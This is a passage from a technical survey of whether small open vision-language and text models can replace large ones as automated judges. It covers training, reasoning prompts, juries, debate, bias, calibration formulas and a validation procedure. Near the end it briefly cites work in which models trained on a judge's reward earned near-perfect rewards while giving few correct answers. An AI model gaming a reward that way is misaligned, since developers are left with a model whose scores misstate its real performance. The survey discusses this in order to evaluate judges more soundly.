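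The 10-point figure is the fairer measure of what training adds, since asking for an explanation requires no training. Added to the 8B model's usual 62.2%, it gives about 72%, more than the untrained 32B model's 68.8%. If the published gains are relative percentages instead of points, the trained model reached about 68%, roughly level with the 32B model. Either way, training improved agreement about as much as a fourfold increase in size, or more. However, the same training data might also improve the 32B model. The agreement figures also don't show whether the trained judge depends less on answer order or length.

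Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL in the same way, which makes it possible to compare training with size. Their data came from about 16,000 text-only judgments. In the first stage, the models imitated judgments that followed a written rubric. In the second, they learned to prefer sound judgments to ones swayed by order, length or formatting. The third stage rewarded them when their scores for single answers were consistent with their choice between the two. The table shows agreement on three sets of text questions:

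| Test set | Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | FairJudge-2B | FairJudge-4B | FairJudge-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM (human verdicts) | 69.6% | 71.5% | 69.3% | 76.8% |
| JudgeLM | 73.8% | 71.2% | 75.1% | 78.8% |
| FairJudge-Benchmark-1K | 66.4% | 62.2% | 67.7% | 71.5% |

The trained 4B judge did about as well as the untrained 8B one, so on these tests training helped roughly as much as doubling the model's size. Size still helped after training, with FairJudge-8B beating FairJudge-2B by 5 to 9 points, although the 4B model did worse than the 2B one on PandaLM. The training data came from JudgeLM records, so PandaLM is the more independent test.

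Training helped less when the task involved images. On the image benchmark from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, it raised the 8B model's average agreement from 67.2% to 69.5%. Agreement rose on six of the ten groups of images, stayed level on one and fell on three. The groups look small. The chart percentages fit a set of 63 items, so the 6-point gain on charts would be only four verdicts. The larger Qwen3-VL-30B scored 66.5% without training, slightly below the untrained 8B model.

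Consistency between scores and pairwise choices rose from 60.6% to 65.5% at 8B. Size seems to help little here, since the untrained text model Qwen2.5-72B reached only 53.8%. The evidence for lower position and length bias is more indirect. FairJudge-8B lost 1 to 3 points of agreement without the second training stage, but that drop does not measure how often its verdicts flip.

### Learning to judge images from text

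Training a model to judge images may not require images. In *FLEX-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 1,000 text-only judgments, each with a long chain of reasoning before the verdict. A 7B text judge wrote the examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores matched GPT-4o's. They expected a model that already connects images with text to apply the same method of judging to both.

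On VL-RewardBench, the trained 7B judge's agreement rose from 36.3% to 48.6%. LLaVA-Critic-7B, which had trained on about 113,000 grading examples with images, reached 43.7%. The 48.6% score also beat those of two models ten times the judge's size that had not been trained to grade, Qwen2-VL-72B (39.5%) and Molmo-72B (44.1%). The trained 7B judge was still wrong on more than half of the pairs, and GPT-4o scored 65.8%.

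Most of the gain came from putting the reasoning before the verdict. When Ko and colleagues trained the judge on the same material with the verdict first, it reached only 39.3%. By that comparison, training with the verdict first added 3 points, and moving the reasoning to the front added another 9. On a test of whether generated images were safe, the same change raised the judge's score from 28.4% to 57.5%.

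With more text examples, the judge kept improving on text tests but eventually got worse on images, probably because it began to lose its ability to use them. Ko and colleagues also trained a version on 1,000 examples with images, which scored 43.8% on VL-RewardBench, and concluded that data quality matters more than including images. Those examples had been selected less carefully, so the comparison can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of images. It does show that including images isn't enough to make good training data for a judge.

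### Why LLaVA-Critic-7B did so much worse on a new benchmark

LLaVA-Critic-7B averaged 79.5% agreement on OpenCQA in the chart study, but Laskar and colleagues measured only 49.5% on M-VL-RewardBench. Most of this 30-point drop occurred on the chart questions themselves, so it does not mainly reflect a failure to transfer from charts to other images.

Agreement had already fallen from 79.5% to 57.0% on M-OpenCQA. The earlier figure partly measured agreement with LLaVA-Critic-70B, the larger critic model, and the newer study also changed the reference model and the test conditions. Moving from charts to general images lowered agreement by only another 7.5 points. Translation was not the main cause, since the English scores were also low, at 56.0% on charts and 50.1% on general images.

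The judge's frequent format errors on the new benchmark explain part of the loss. These errors and its collapse on two-criteria prompts suggest that its training made it depend heavily on familiar instructions.

A comparison with its own starting point is more favourable. Xiong and colleagues built the critic from LLaVA-OneVision, and the results that Ko and colleagues list for VL-RewardBench include both 7B models:

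| Task in VL-RewardBench | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 32.2% | 47.4% |
| Hallucination | 20.1% | 38.5% |
| Reasoning | 57.1% | 53.8% |
| All pairs | 29.6% | 43.7% |

Critic training carried over to new images, adding 14 points overall on a benchmark it was not designed for, though reasoning fell slightly. It did not make a 2024 model as good as newer models without critic training, such as Qwen3-VL-4B, and its results on familiar prompts were far too optimistic.

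### Explanations and longer reasoning

Many judging prompts ask for an explanation, partly to improve the verdict. When Laskar and colleagues removed this request, agreement fell by 2.2 points for Qwen3-VL-2B and 4 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. Explanations helped the larger model more, so asking for one slightly widens the gap between these two sizes.

The prompt listed the winner before the reasoning, so it is unclear why the explanation helped. The request may have changed how the model approached the task, or the two prompts may have led to different rates of format errors. Putting reasoning first had a 9-point effect in the Flex-Judge experiment, which suggests that 2 to 4 points is a low estimate of how much reasoning can help, although that judge had been trained to reason.

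Longer reasoning is a mixed blessing for small judges. On *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee and colleagues tested six models both with and without a reasoning mode. Reasoning improved the overall score of five of them, by 0.035 to 0.077. The exception was Qwen3-VL-8B, which fell from 0.738 to 0.655. The table shows where it lost ground, with the direct result first and the reasoning result second in each cell:

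| Change to the input | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| *Score should fall (Bias-Deviation)* | | |
| Black image | 0.336, 0.177 | 0.237, 0.293 |
| No image or question | 0.913, 0.412 | 0.642, 0.806 |
| Unrelated image | 0.622, 0.529 | 0.648, 0.476 |
| *Score should stay the same (Bias-Conformity)* | | |
| Description added | 0.803, 0.883 | 0.840, 0.886 |

With reasoning, the 8B judge graded answers much more often when the image or the question was missing. Reasoning at length may lead a model to invent a plausible context for the answer, but this is a guess. The Qwen team releases the reasoning and non-reasoning versions as separately trained models, so the difference may come from training instead. Even the 30B-A3B judge, which improved overall, reacted less to an unrelated image when it reasoned.

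Reasoning also takes time. FairJudge-8B needed almost 17 minutes to judge 1,000 text samples with full reasoning and 79 seconds when it gave only the verdict. Yang, Feng and colleagues describe the loss of quality from omitting the reasoning as marginal. The loss may be small because they had trained the model to make its verdicts without reasoning match those with it.

### Prompts that make the judge inspect each input

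Lee and colleagues tried two prompts that told a judge to look at the image, an approach that requires no retraining. The simpler prompt told the judge to check the question, the image and the answer. The more detailed one told it to break the grading criteria into parts, inspect each input in turn, and then combine the findings into a score.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Told to check all inputs | Step-by-step inspection |
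|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning mode | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.653 |

The step-by-step prompt raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score by 0.066, whereas going from 7B to 72B raised Qwen2.5-VL's score by 0.027 and lowered LLaVA-Critic's by 0.019. Still, the reasoning 8B model with the best prompt scored slightly below the direct 8B model, which reached 0.738 with the ordinary prompt.

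With step-by-step inspection, LLaVA-Critic-7B's total barely changed, but two of its components shifted a lot. The model's reaction to a black image almost doubled, from 0.238 to 0.453, while its steadiness when text was laid over the image fell from 0.864 to 0.735. A judge that examines the image more closely apparently also reacts more to things in it that should not matter. GPT-5 mini showed a milder version of the same trade-off.

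Greater size had the opposite effect on LLaVA-Critic, with the 72B model steadier than the 7B one and less sensitive to a missing image. The inspection prompt might therefore suit a large judge better than a small one, because the large judge is steadier to begin with. Lee and colleagues did not test the prompt on a 72B model.

### Replacing one judge with another

Developers often replace a judge with a larger or newer model and assume that the new scores are more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this assumption with text judges. They compared the Qwen3 models at 1.7B, 4B, 14B and 32B with four successive releases of the commercial MiniMax model, from M2 to M2.7. The table shows the ends of the Qwen3 ladder and the best judge on each test set:

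| Test set | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 419 pairs designed to mislead judges | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM, 894 pairs | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, 1,997 pairs | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict, 200 graded technical answers | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

A judge nearly 19 times larger did much better on LLMBar, somewhat better on Chatbot Arena, and no better on the other two. Most of the LLMBar gain came in the step from 1.7B to 4B, since the 4B model already reached 61.7%. The researchers tested every step between neighbouring models, 18 in all. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7B to 4B was statistically significant, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena.

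No MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before it, and consecutive releases never differed by more than 2.2 points. A test on a few hundred pairs can easily miss a difference that small, so the releases may not be equally good. Still, the results suggest that a newer version number is a poor reason to expect better verdicts.

Stronger judges were less biased on LLMBar. The flip rate was 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. When harmless padding was added to answers, measured length bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax. Across the eight main judges, accuracy and flip rate correlated at −0.957. Some of this correlation is automatic, because every flip includes one wrong verdict. MiniMax-M2.7, the newest release, still flipped on 14.7% of the pairs.

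### Juries of small judges

A jury collects several verdicts on the same pair and takes the majority. If the votes were independent, this would be a cheap substitute for size. A judge that is right with probability *p* would give a correct majority of three with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with 62.2% of the verdicts on M-VL-RewardBench. If its errors were independent from one run to the next, a majority vote over three runs would agree with 67.9%, almost matching the 32B model's 68.8% with about three quarters of the computation.

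Real votes are not independent, because a judge that gets a pair wrong once tends to get it wrong again. Suppose a judge is always right on 55 of 100 pairs, always wrong on 31, and right half the time on the other 14. It is right on 62 pairs on average. A majority of three votes is also right on 62, because voting changes nothing on the first two groups and is still right only half the time on the third. Voting helps only on pairs where the judge is usually but not always right, and it does harm on pairs where the judge is usually but not always wrong.

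Yang, Hou and Yang describe this with an error correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 when one mistake says nothing about the next vote and 1 when all votes on a pair are right or wrong together. In their model, the chance of a correct vote, *q*, varies from pair to pair. It follows a beta distribution with parameters *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, where *s* = 1/*ρ* − 1. The jury's accuracy is then the average of 3*q*² − 2*q*³ over all pairs. For *p* = 0.622 and *ρ* = 0.7, the average of *q*² is 0.5515 and the average of *q*³ is 0.5147, which gives 62.5%. The same calculation for other values shows how quickly the benefit disappears:

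| Error correlation | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.9% | 72.0% |
| 0.3 | 64.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.7 | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| 0.95 | 62.2% | 62.2% |

On LLMBar, the researchers measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of repeated MiniMax votes and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3, which are at the bottom of this table. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of the pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The model that accounts for correlation predicted jury accuracy with a median error below 1 point, while assuming independent votes gave errors of about 8 points on LLMBar and 9 on PandaLM.

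Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, presumably because the same pairs mislead many models. Repeated votes share any position bias too, unless the order of the answers changes between votes.

Majority voting worked better with the image judges that Ko and colleagues had trained to reason. On GenAI-Bench, a test of generated and edited images and video, it raised agreement from 45.2% to 49.3% for the Qwen2.5-VL version and from 40.7% to 46.0% for the Qwen2.5-Omni version. Ko and colleagues attribute the gains to more varied chains of reasoning, which would make errors less correlated. Earlier tests of judges without such training had found that voting could reduce accuracy on VL-RewardBench. A developer can check whether voting is worthwhile by collecting a few repeated votes and counting how often they differ, since identical votes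 cannot change the result.

### Debate with a stronger judge

In a debate, two judges see each other's arguments and can revise their verdicts. Yang, Hou and Yang let pairs of judges exchange up to three rounds of rebuttals on LLMBar. When Qwen3-1.7B debated one of three much stronger judges, final accuracy was 29 to 32 points higher than after the first round. Accuracy rose only 0.5 to 5 points in debates between models of the same family or between two strong judges.

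The large gains may have little to do with the debate itself. If the program could not read a judge's verdict in the first round, it recorded a vote for answer A. If it could not read one in a later round, it kept the judge's previous verdict. The researchers did not save the replies or count these failures, so they cannot rule out that some of the improvement came from judges producing a readable verdict on the second attempt. They treat the result as a reason to keep better records, not as evidence that debate works.

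Even at face value, the results do not show that debating a small judge made a large one more accurate. The highest accuracy reported for a pair that included a small Qwen3 judge was 89.7%, from Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1, while GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on its own.

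## Whether a small open model can replace a large one as judge

Privacy is one practical reason to use a small judge. Laskar and colleagues point out in the chart study that companies may refuse to send proprietary charts to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Open models can rival commercial judges, but those that do often have 70 to 400 billion parameters. An open judge also makes results easier to reproduce. Providers change their hosted models, sometimes without notice, so Norman and colleagues describe their figures as a snapshot of five weeks in 2026. A developer who keeps the weights, the prompt and the parser can rerun the same judge at any time.

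Privacy and reproducibility are reasons to choose an open model of any size. Only memory and cost favour a small judge. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 2 GB per billion parameters, or about 4 GB at 2B, 16 GB at 8B and 144 GB at 72B. The text and image need some additional memory. A 2B judge therefore runs on a cheap graphics card, while a 72B judge needs at least two of the 80 GB cards found in data centres.

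The saving in money is smaller than the difference in memory suggests. In *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges*, Laskar and colleagues measured about 110 tokens per second for a 2B judge and 63 for 7B judges on the same card. They put the rent for a suitable cloud machine at $0.30 to $0.50 an hour for the 2B judge and $0.70 to $0.90 for the 7B ones. At those speeds, 100,000 replies of 300 tokens each would cost roughly $30 for the 2B judge and $106 for a 7B judge. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the rented cards are slower than the one tested, which would raise the cost, and processing many replies at once would lower it. For a single evaluation, a few hundred human labels could easily cost more than the amount saved. The saving matters more when a judge runs continuously, as it does during training.

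*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports replacing a 235B mixture-of-experts judge used in training, which occupied four servers, with Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one. The replacement was chosen because it averaged 84.0% on JudgeBench, against 77.5% for the 235B model, and 76.5% against 76.1% on RewardBench 2. Both are text benchmarks, and the smaller judge was also newer.

A developer who wants to repeat this with images usually assumes that a small judge is right if it agrees with a large one, that benchmark results carry over to other data, and that the remaining errors are random and average out.

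### Agreement with a large judge

The small judges in the chart study had to reproduce the judgments of GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B, so the results mean little unless those two models grade well. The evidence that they do is the human check mentioned earlier, in which human scores differed on average by 0.93 points from GPT-4o's and 0.81 from LLaVA-Critic-70B's. Two of the study's authors did the rating, and they saw a reference answer for half of the 100 items.

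An average difference below 1 is weak support on a five-point scale. If the human ratings were evenly divided among 3, 4 and 5, a judge that gave every answer a 4 would differ from them by only 0.67 on average. The authors also rated answers one at a time, so their check doesn't cover the pairwise verdicts that the study's agreement figures depend on.

A small judge that scores close to the large one also won't necessarily score close to people. LLaVA-Critic-7B's scores differed from LLaVA-Critic-70B's by about 0.4 points. If the 100 rated items are typical, the small judge's average distance from the human ratings could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.2 points, depending on whether its scores were closer to the human ratings than the large judge's or further away.

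The check on GPT-5 in *Lost in Translation* is stronger. Three evaluators reviewed 300 of GPT-5's verdicts on chart questions, and at least two of them agreed with it in 93.5% of cases. A single evaluator would have agreed less often, about 84% of the time if the three had agreed with GPT-5 independently and equally often.

Laskar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-32B agreed with GPT-5 on 67.4% of the chart pairs. If the majority is taken as correct, GPT-5's mistakes can make this figure differ from Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy by at most 6.5 points, so the smaller model was right on between 61% and 74% of the pairs. Its accuracy would be 70% if the two models' errors were independent.

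Large judges can do much worse on other material. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) compared two of them with human raters. Gemini-3 scored every model too favourably, by 0.36 to 1.08 points. GPT-4o overrated GPT-5, a model from its own family, more than any other, and underrated the open models. The study concludes that such judges still cannot replace human evaluation. A small judge that perfectly imitated Gemini-3 would be just as lenient. Because that leniency varied by up to 0.72 points between models, the small judge could also rank them in the wrong order.

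### From a benchmark to one's own data

A small judge can be a good substitute on one benchmark and a poor one on another. In Norman and colleagues' test, Qwen 3 8B matched 81.0% of the human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, which put it 4 points behind the best of the 21 judges. On the harder JudgeBench, it was right on 64.5% of the pairs, while the best judge was right on 96.4%. Larger models can be inconsistent too. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

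*Apertus 1.5* reports a similar case, in which the mixture-of-experts judge Qwen3.5-35B-A3B slightly outscored the 235B judge on JudgeBench but trailed it by more than 10 points on RewardBench 2. Much of that gap came from the Ties category, where the smaller judge scored 44.0% and the larger one 76.0%. If the developers had run only JudgeBench, the smaller model would have seemed a safe choice.

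*SLMJury* compared 16 text judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Phi-4 was the best at marking answers right or wrong but came ninth at scoring conversations. Accuracy was also lower on general questions than on mathematics, by less than 10% in some model families and by nearly 40% in others.

Khanbayov and Kurban found that judges' use of visual evidence varied more between tasks than between judges, and they conclude that success on one benchmark does not guarantee success on another. The clearest example among the judges discussed here is LLaVA-Critic-7B, which fell below 50% on a new benchmark. Developers therefore need to know how hard the pairs in their intended task are, which they cannot learn from a published average.

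### Random errors and systematic errors

Even a weak judge could rank two systems correctly if its errors were random, because enough verdicts would average them out. Suppose system X truly gives the better answer in 55% of comparisons with system Y, and a judge picks the better answer with probability *a*, whichever system wrote it. The share of comparisons that X appears to win is then

0.55*a* + 0.45(1 − *a*) = 0.5 + 0.05(2*a* − 1)

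The judge's errors shrink X's 5-point lead over an even split by the factor 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the judge's accuracy. The number of comparisons needed to detect the lead is roughly 1.96 divided by the square of the shrunken lead, for a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the true lead. The table shows the results for a perfect judge and for judges with 69% and 62% accuracy, about what Qwen3-VL-32B and 8B achieved on M-VL-RewardBench.

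| Judge's accuracy | X appears to win | Comparisons needed | Chance of detecting the lead with 1,200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55.0% | about 780 | 93% |
| 69% | 51.9% | about 5,400 | 26% |
| 62% | 51.2% | about 13,600 | 13% |

The less accurate judge needs 2.5 times as many comparisons as the 69% judge. But a 32B model does about four times as much computation per verdict as an 8B model, so the small judge would still need less computation in total. This is the strongest argument for a small judge, provided that test questions are plentiful and the errors are random.

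Now let the judge favour longer answers. Call *g* the difference between its accuracy when the longer answer is better and its accuracy when the shorter one is, and let *a* be the average of the two accuracies. Y's answer is the longer one in a share *L* of the pairs, regardless of which answer is better. X then appears to win

0.5 + 0.05(2*a* − 1) − (2*L* − 1)*g* / 2

An 8B and a 90B judge both had a *g* of about 26 points in the tests of length bias described earlier. If Y's answers are longer in 60% of the pairs, a gap of that size lowers X's measured win rate by 2.6 points. X would then win 48.6% of the comparisons with the 62% judge and 49.3% with the 69% judge, so both would rank X below Y even though X is the better system.

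More comparisons make this worse, because the result becomes more precise around the wrong value. The table shows the 95% range within which X's apparent win rate would fall with the 62% judge:

| Comparisons | Random errors only | Judge also favours longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48.1% to 54.3% | 45.5% to 51.7% |
| 10,000 | 50.2% to 52.2% | 47.6% to 49.6% |
| 100,000 | 50.9% to 51.5% | 48.3% to 48.9% |

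A careful developer would report no clear difference after 1,000 comparisons, but would confidently choose the worse system after 100,000. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest bias can produce a false claim about which is better. Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't help, since a biased judge can be very consistent. The developer has to measure the bias, which requires human labels.

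### A validation procedure

The following checks would show whether a small judge is good enough for a particular task:

1. People label a sample of answers from the task itself, without seeing any judge's verdict. At least two people should label each item, because their disagreement shows how much accuracy is possible. The sample has to be fairly large. If an 8B and a 32B judge differ in accuracy by 6.6 points and reach different verdicts on 30% of the pairs, detecting the difference takes about 540 labelled pairs.
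2. The judge sees every pair in both orders, and the developer reports the flip rate as well as the average accuracy.
3. The developer counts unreadable replies separately and gives accuracy both with and without them, since a better parser or constrained decoding may fix the format.
4. The developer measures *g*, the length-bias gap from the example above.
5. The judge grades the sample again without the image, and once more with an unrelated image. If its accuracy stays the same, its verdicts come from the text.
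6. The developer plants one factual error in each of a set of correct answers and checks that the judge prefers the original. Harmless rewordings serve as a control.

The fifth check should include an unrelated image because some judges change their verdicts far more often when the image is missing than when it is wrong. In Khanbayov and Kurban's audit, four commercial judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was blank but in only 57% when it belonged to another question. Four general-purpose open judges of 7 to 11 billion parameters changed theirs in 24% of cases with a blank image and 41% with an unrelated one. Testing with only a blank image would have overstated how much the commercial judges' verdicts depended on what the image showed.

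Small judges of similar size can differ widely in how well they detect planted errors. VisualPRM-8B, a model trained to check visual reasoning step by step, scored correct reasoning above a version with a visual error 85% of the time, averaged over four datasets. Gemini-3.5-Flash did so 87% of the time and GPT-4o 65%. Qwen3-VL-8B reached only 21% on chart questions and 45% on a set of visual illusions and hallucinations, although the test counts equal scores as failures, which may explain part of the difference. In *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark of judges for assistance to visually impaired people, the small judges Kimi-VL-A3B and Youtu-VL-4B scored only 14.9% and 21.6% on answers with one planted error.

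Norman and colleagues propose a similar minimum protocol for text judges. It adds at least three repeated runs, a second benchmark of a different kind, and a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. This measure, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. For verdicts evenly split between two answers, *p*ₑ is 50% and κ equals 2*a* − 1, the factor by which random errors shrink a lead. Accuracies of 62% and 69% correspond to κ of 0.24 and 0.38, which gives a more sober picture of both judges than the percentages do.

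### What the Judge Reliability Harness tests

Software can automate some of these checks. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation that takes existing graded responses, has a language model alter them, and checks the judge's verdicts on the results. A person can accept, edit or reject each altered response. The main tests are:

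- rewriting a response so that its correct label is reversed, which should change the verdict;
- changing only blank lines, spaces or indentation, which should not;
- paraphrasing the response, or making it longer or shorter with the same content, which should not change the verdict either;
- submitting the same response several times;
- writing new responses for every level of a scoring scale.

A further mode edits the transcripts of AI agents so that they break or satisfy a rule.

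Dev and colleagues tried the tool on four judges and found that none was reliable in every test. The judges did worse after layout changes than after paraphrasing on two of the three benchmarks where both were tested. On a set of harmful requests, for example, they averaged 50% to 62% after the three layout changes and 72% after paraphrasing.

Each of these benchmarks supplied only ten original responses, so the detailed results are very uncertain. Seven correct verdicts out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 35% to 93%. The scoring also mixes wrong verdicts with unstable ones, because the harness compares the verdict with the expected label and not with the judge's verdict on the original response. A judge that gave the same wrong score before and after a change in spacing would fail a test of stability.

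Llama 4 Maverick 17B was the cheapest judge and among the most reliable, costing about a twentieth as much as GPT-4o per percentage point of accuracy. Dev and colleagues take this as evidence that smaller open models can match expensive ones. However, "17B" counts only Maverick's active parameters. The model has about 400 billion in total, so it needs far more memory than a dense 72B model. The harness tests how models judge text, mostly single responses, so a developer who grades images would need to add tests for answer order and for the image.

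### Correcting results for known error rates

When the judge only labels answers as good or bad, the developer can correct the total for its mistakes. Let *θ* be the true share of bad answers, TPR the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags a share

*f* = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *θ*

and solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*f* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

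Suppose the judge flags 80% of bad answers, 20% of good ones, and 32% of all answers. The corrected share of bad answers is (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 20%.

The two error rates have to come from a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds confidence intervals that account for uncertainty from both this set and the test set. With a weak judge, this uncertainty can be large because the correction divides by a small number. If the developer in the example mistakenly put the FPR at 15%, the estimate would rise from 20% to 26%. For a judge that flags 60% of bad answers and 40% of good ones, the same 5-point mistake would raise the estimate from 20% to 36%.

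*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a more stable method, constrained maximum likelihood. It estimates *θ*, TPR and FPR together from a small set of answers with both human and judge labels and a much larger set with only judge labels. The estimates are the three values that make all the observed labels most probable. Each answer in the human-labelled set contributes the probability of its combination of labels, such as *θ* × TPR for a bad answer that the judge flagged. Each of the other answers contributes *f*, the probability that the judge flags an answer, if the judge flagged it, and 1 − *f* if the judge did not.

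The constraint keeps the error rates within plausible limits. Suppose people label 100 answers, 20 as bad and 80 as good, and the judge flagged 16 in each group. The method computes a 75% credible interval for each rate, here roughly 67% to 87% for TPR and 16% to 26% for FPR. It then considers only values inside these intervals, which narrow as people label more answers.

On tests with real text data, one of which used an 8B judge, this reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group reduced the error by up to about 30% when human labels were scarce. However, if an interval misses the true rate, the estimate can have a bias that more judge verdicts do not remove. When bad answers are rare, a wrong FPR distorts the estimate most. The method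 also handles only two labels, so it does not apply directly to five-point scores.

Shen and colleagues' formulas also imply that a weak judge can contribute little. Without the constraint, adding unlimited verdicts from the judge can at best multiply the variance of a human-only estimate by 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. For evenly split labels and symmetric errors, *ρ* is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the judge's accuracy. Unlimited verdicts from a 62% accurate judge therefore reduce the variance as much as about 6% more human labels would, and those from a 69% judge as much as about 17% more. Verdicts from a 90% judge would be equivalent to having nearly three times as many human labels. The sample sizes in the example of systems X and Y avoid this limit only because they are calculated on the assumption that the judge's errors are symmetric.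 A developer who has to estimate a weak judge's error rates from human labels could compare the two systems almost as well with those labels alone.

Calibrating a judge once and reusing its error rates for many models works only if the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them. A judge that favours long answers, for example, makes different mistakes on models whose answers differ in length. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore says that sharing a calibration set across models requires justification. It recommends reporting how much the judge's error rates differ between the compared models, with a confidence interval.

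### Passing hard cases to a larger judge

A small judge can pass a case on when its verdict changes with the order of the answers, when its reply is still unreadable after a second attempt, or when it assigns a low probability to its verdict. The developer can set the probability threshold on one part of the human-labelled sample and test it on the rest.

Suppose, as before, that Qwen3-VL-4B flips on 36.4% of the pairs in M-VL-RewardBench and is right on 68.7% of the others. Under this rule, the developer accepts the 4B model's verdicts on the pairs where it doesn't flip and sends the rest to the 32B model, again in both orders. This takes about half the computation of judging every pair with the 32B model. If the 32B model were right on 60% of the flipped pairs, which are probably harder, the combination would be right on about 66% of all pairs, compared with 62% for the 4B model alone and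 69% for the 32B model alone.

The rule saves computation but not necessarily memory, because the developer still needs a machine that can hold the larger judge. The developer may be able to solve this by collecting the hard cases and renting such a machine for an hour. If the developer chose a small judge for privacy, the cases cannot go to an outside service, and it may be better to have a person inside the organisation grade them.

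No such rule catches errors that the judge makes with confidence in both orders. In this example, almost a third of the accepted verdicts are wrong. People should therefore also check a random sample of the accepted cases. If too many are wrong, the small judge is unsuitable, however well the escalation works.

### Four uses of a verdict

The accuracy a judge needs depends on how its verdicts are used. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers use verdicts to compare models, filter synthetic training data and supply rewards during training. A verdict can also determine what happens to a single answer, such as whether a user sees it.

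A judge's errors matter least when it ranks systems, because random errors average out and equal leniency toward every system leaves the order unchanged. Pairwise verdicts usually suit ranking better than absolute scores. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) argues that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge changes. But the number of pairings grows quickly, from one for two systems to 45 for ten. A small judge is best suited to ranking systems that write answers of similar length and style, as two versions of the same model often do.

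A judge used to filter training data can make many mistakes and still improve the data. If 70% of the candidate answers are good, a judge with 62% accuracy on both good and bad answers raises that share to 79% among the answers it keeps, and a judge with 69% accuracy raises it to 84%. The weaker judge discards 38% of the good answers, which may not matter if more are easy to produce. Its biases matter more, since a judge that prefers long answers makes the training data longer.

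Choosing the best of several answers is harder than these percentages suggest. On chart questions in Khanbayov and Kurban's audit, the share of judges' choices that contradicted the chart ranged from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 71% for Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. VisualPRM-8B chose a contradictory answer 42% of the time, although it was among the best at detecting planted errors. Developers who want a judge to choose between answers should therefore test it on that task.

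A judge with systematic errors is riskiest when it supplies a training reward. Training pushes a model towards whatever the judge rewards, so a small preference for confident detail can become a large change in how the model writes. Khanbayov and Kurban cite work on text in which models earned almost perfect rewards while giving few correct answers. The *Apertus 1.5* team chose its 27B judge for this purpose, and that judge's largest advantage over the 235B judge was on a test of whether judges score substance above style. That kind of test is more informative for a training reward than average agreement. Developers also need to repeat the human check during training, because the model's answers become less like the ones used to validate the judge.

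When each verdict decides about a single answer, the judge's errors do not average out. Correcting for known error rates can fix the estimated share of bad answers but cannot identify which answers are bad. A judge with 62% accuracy would misjudge 38 of every 100 answers, and even 69% is far too low for a safety check. For this use, a small judge can at most sort the cases, and a stronger judge or a person should decide those where a mistake would have serious consequences.
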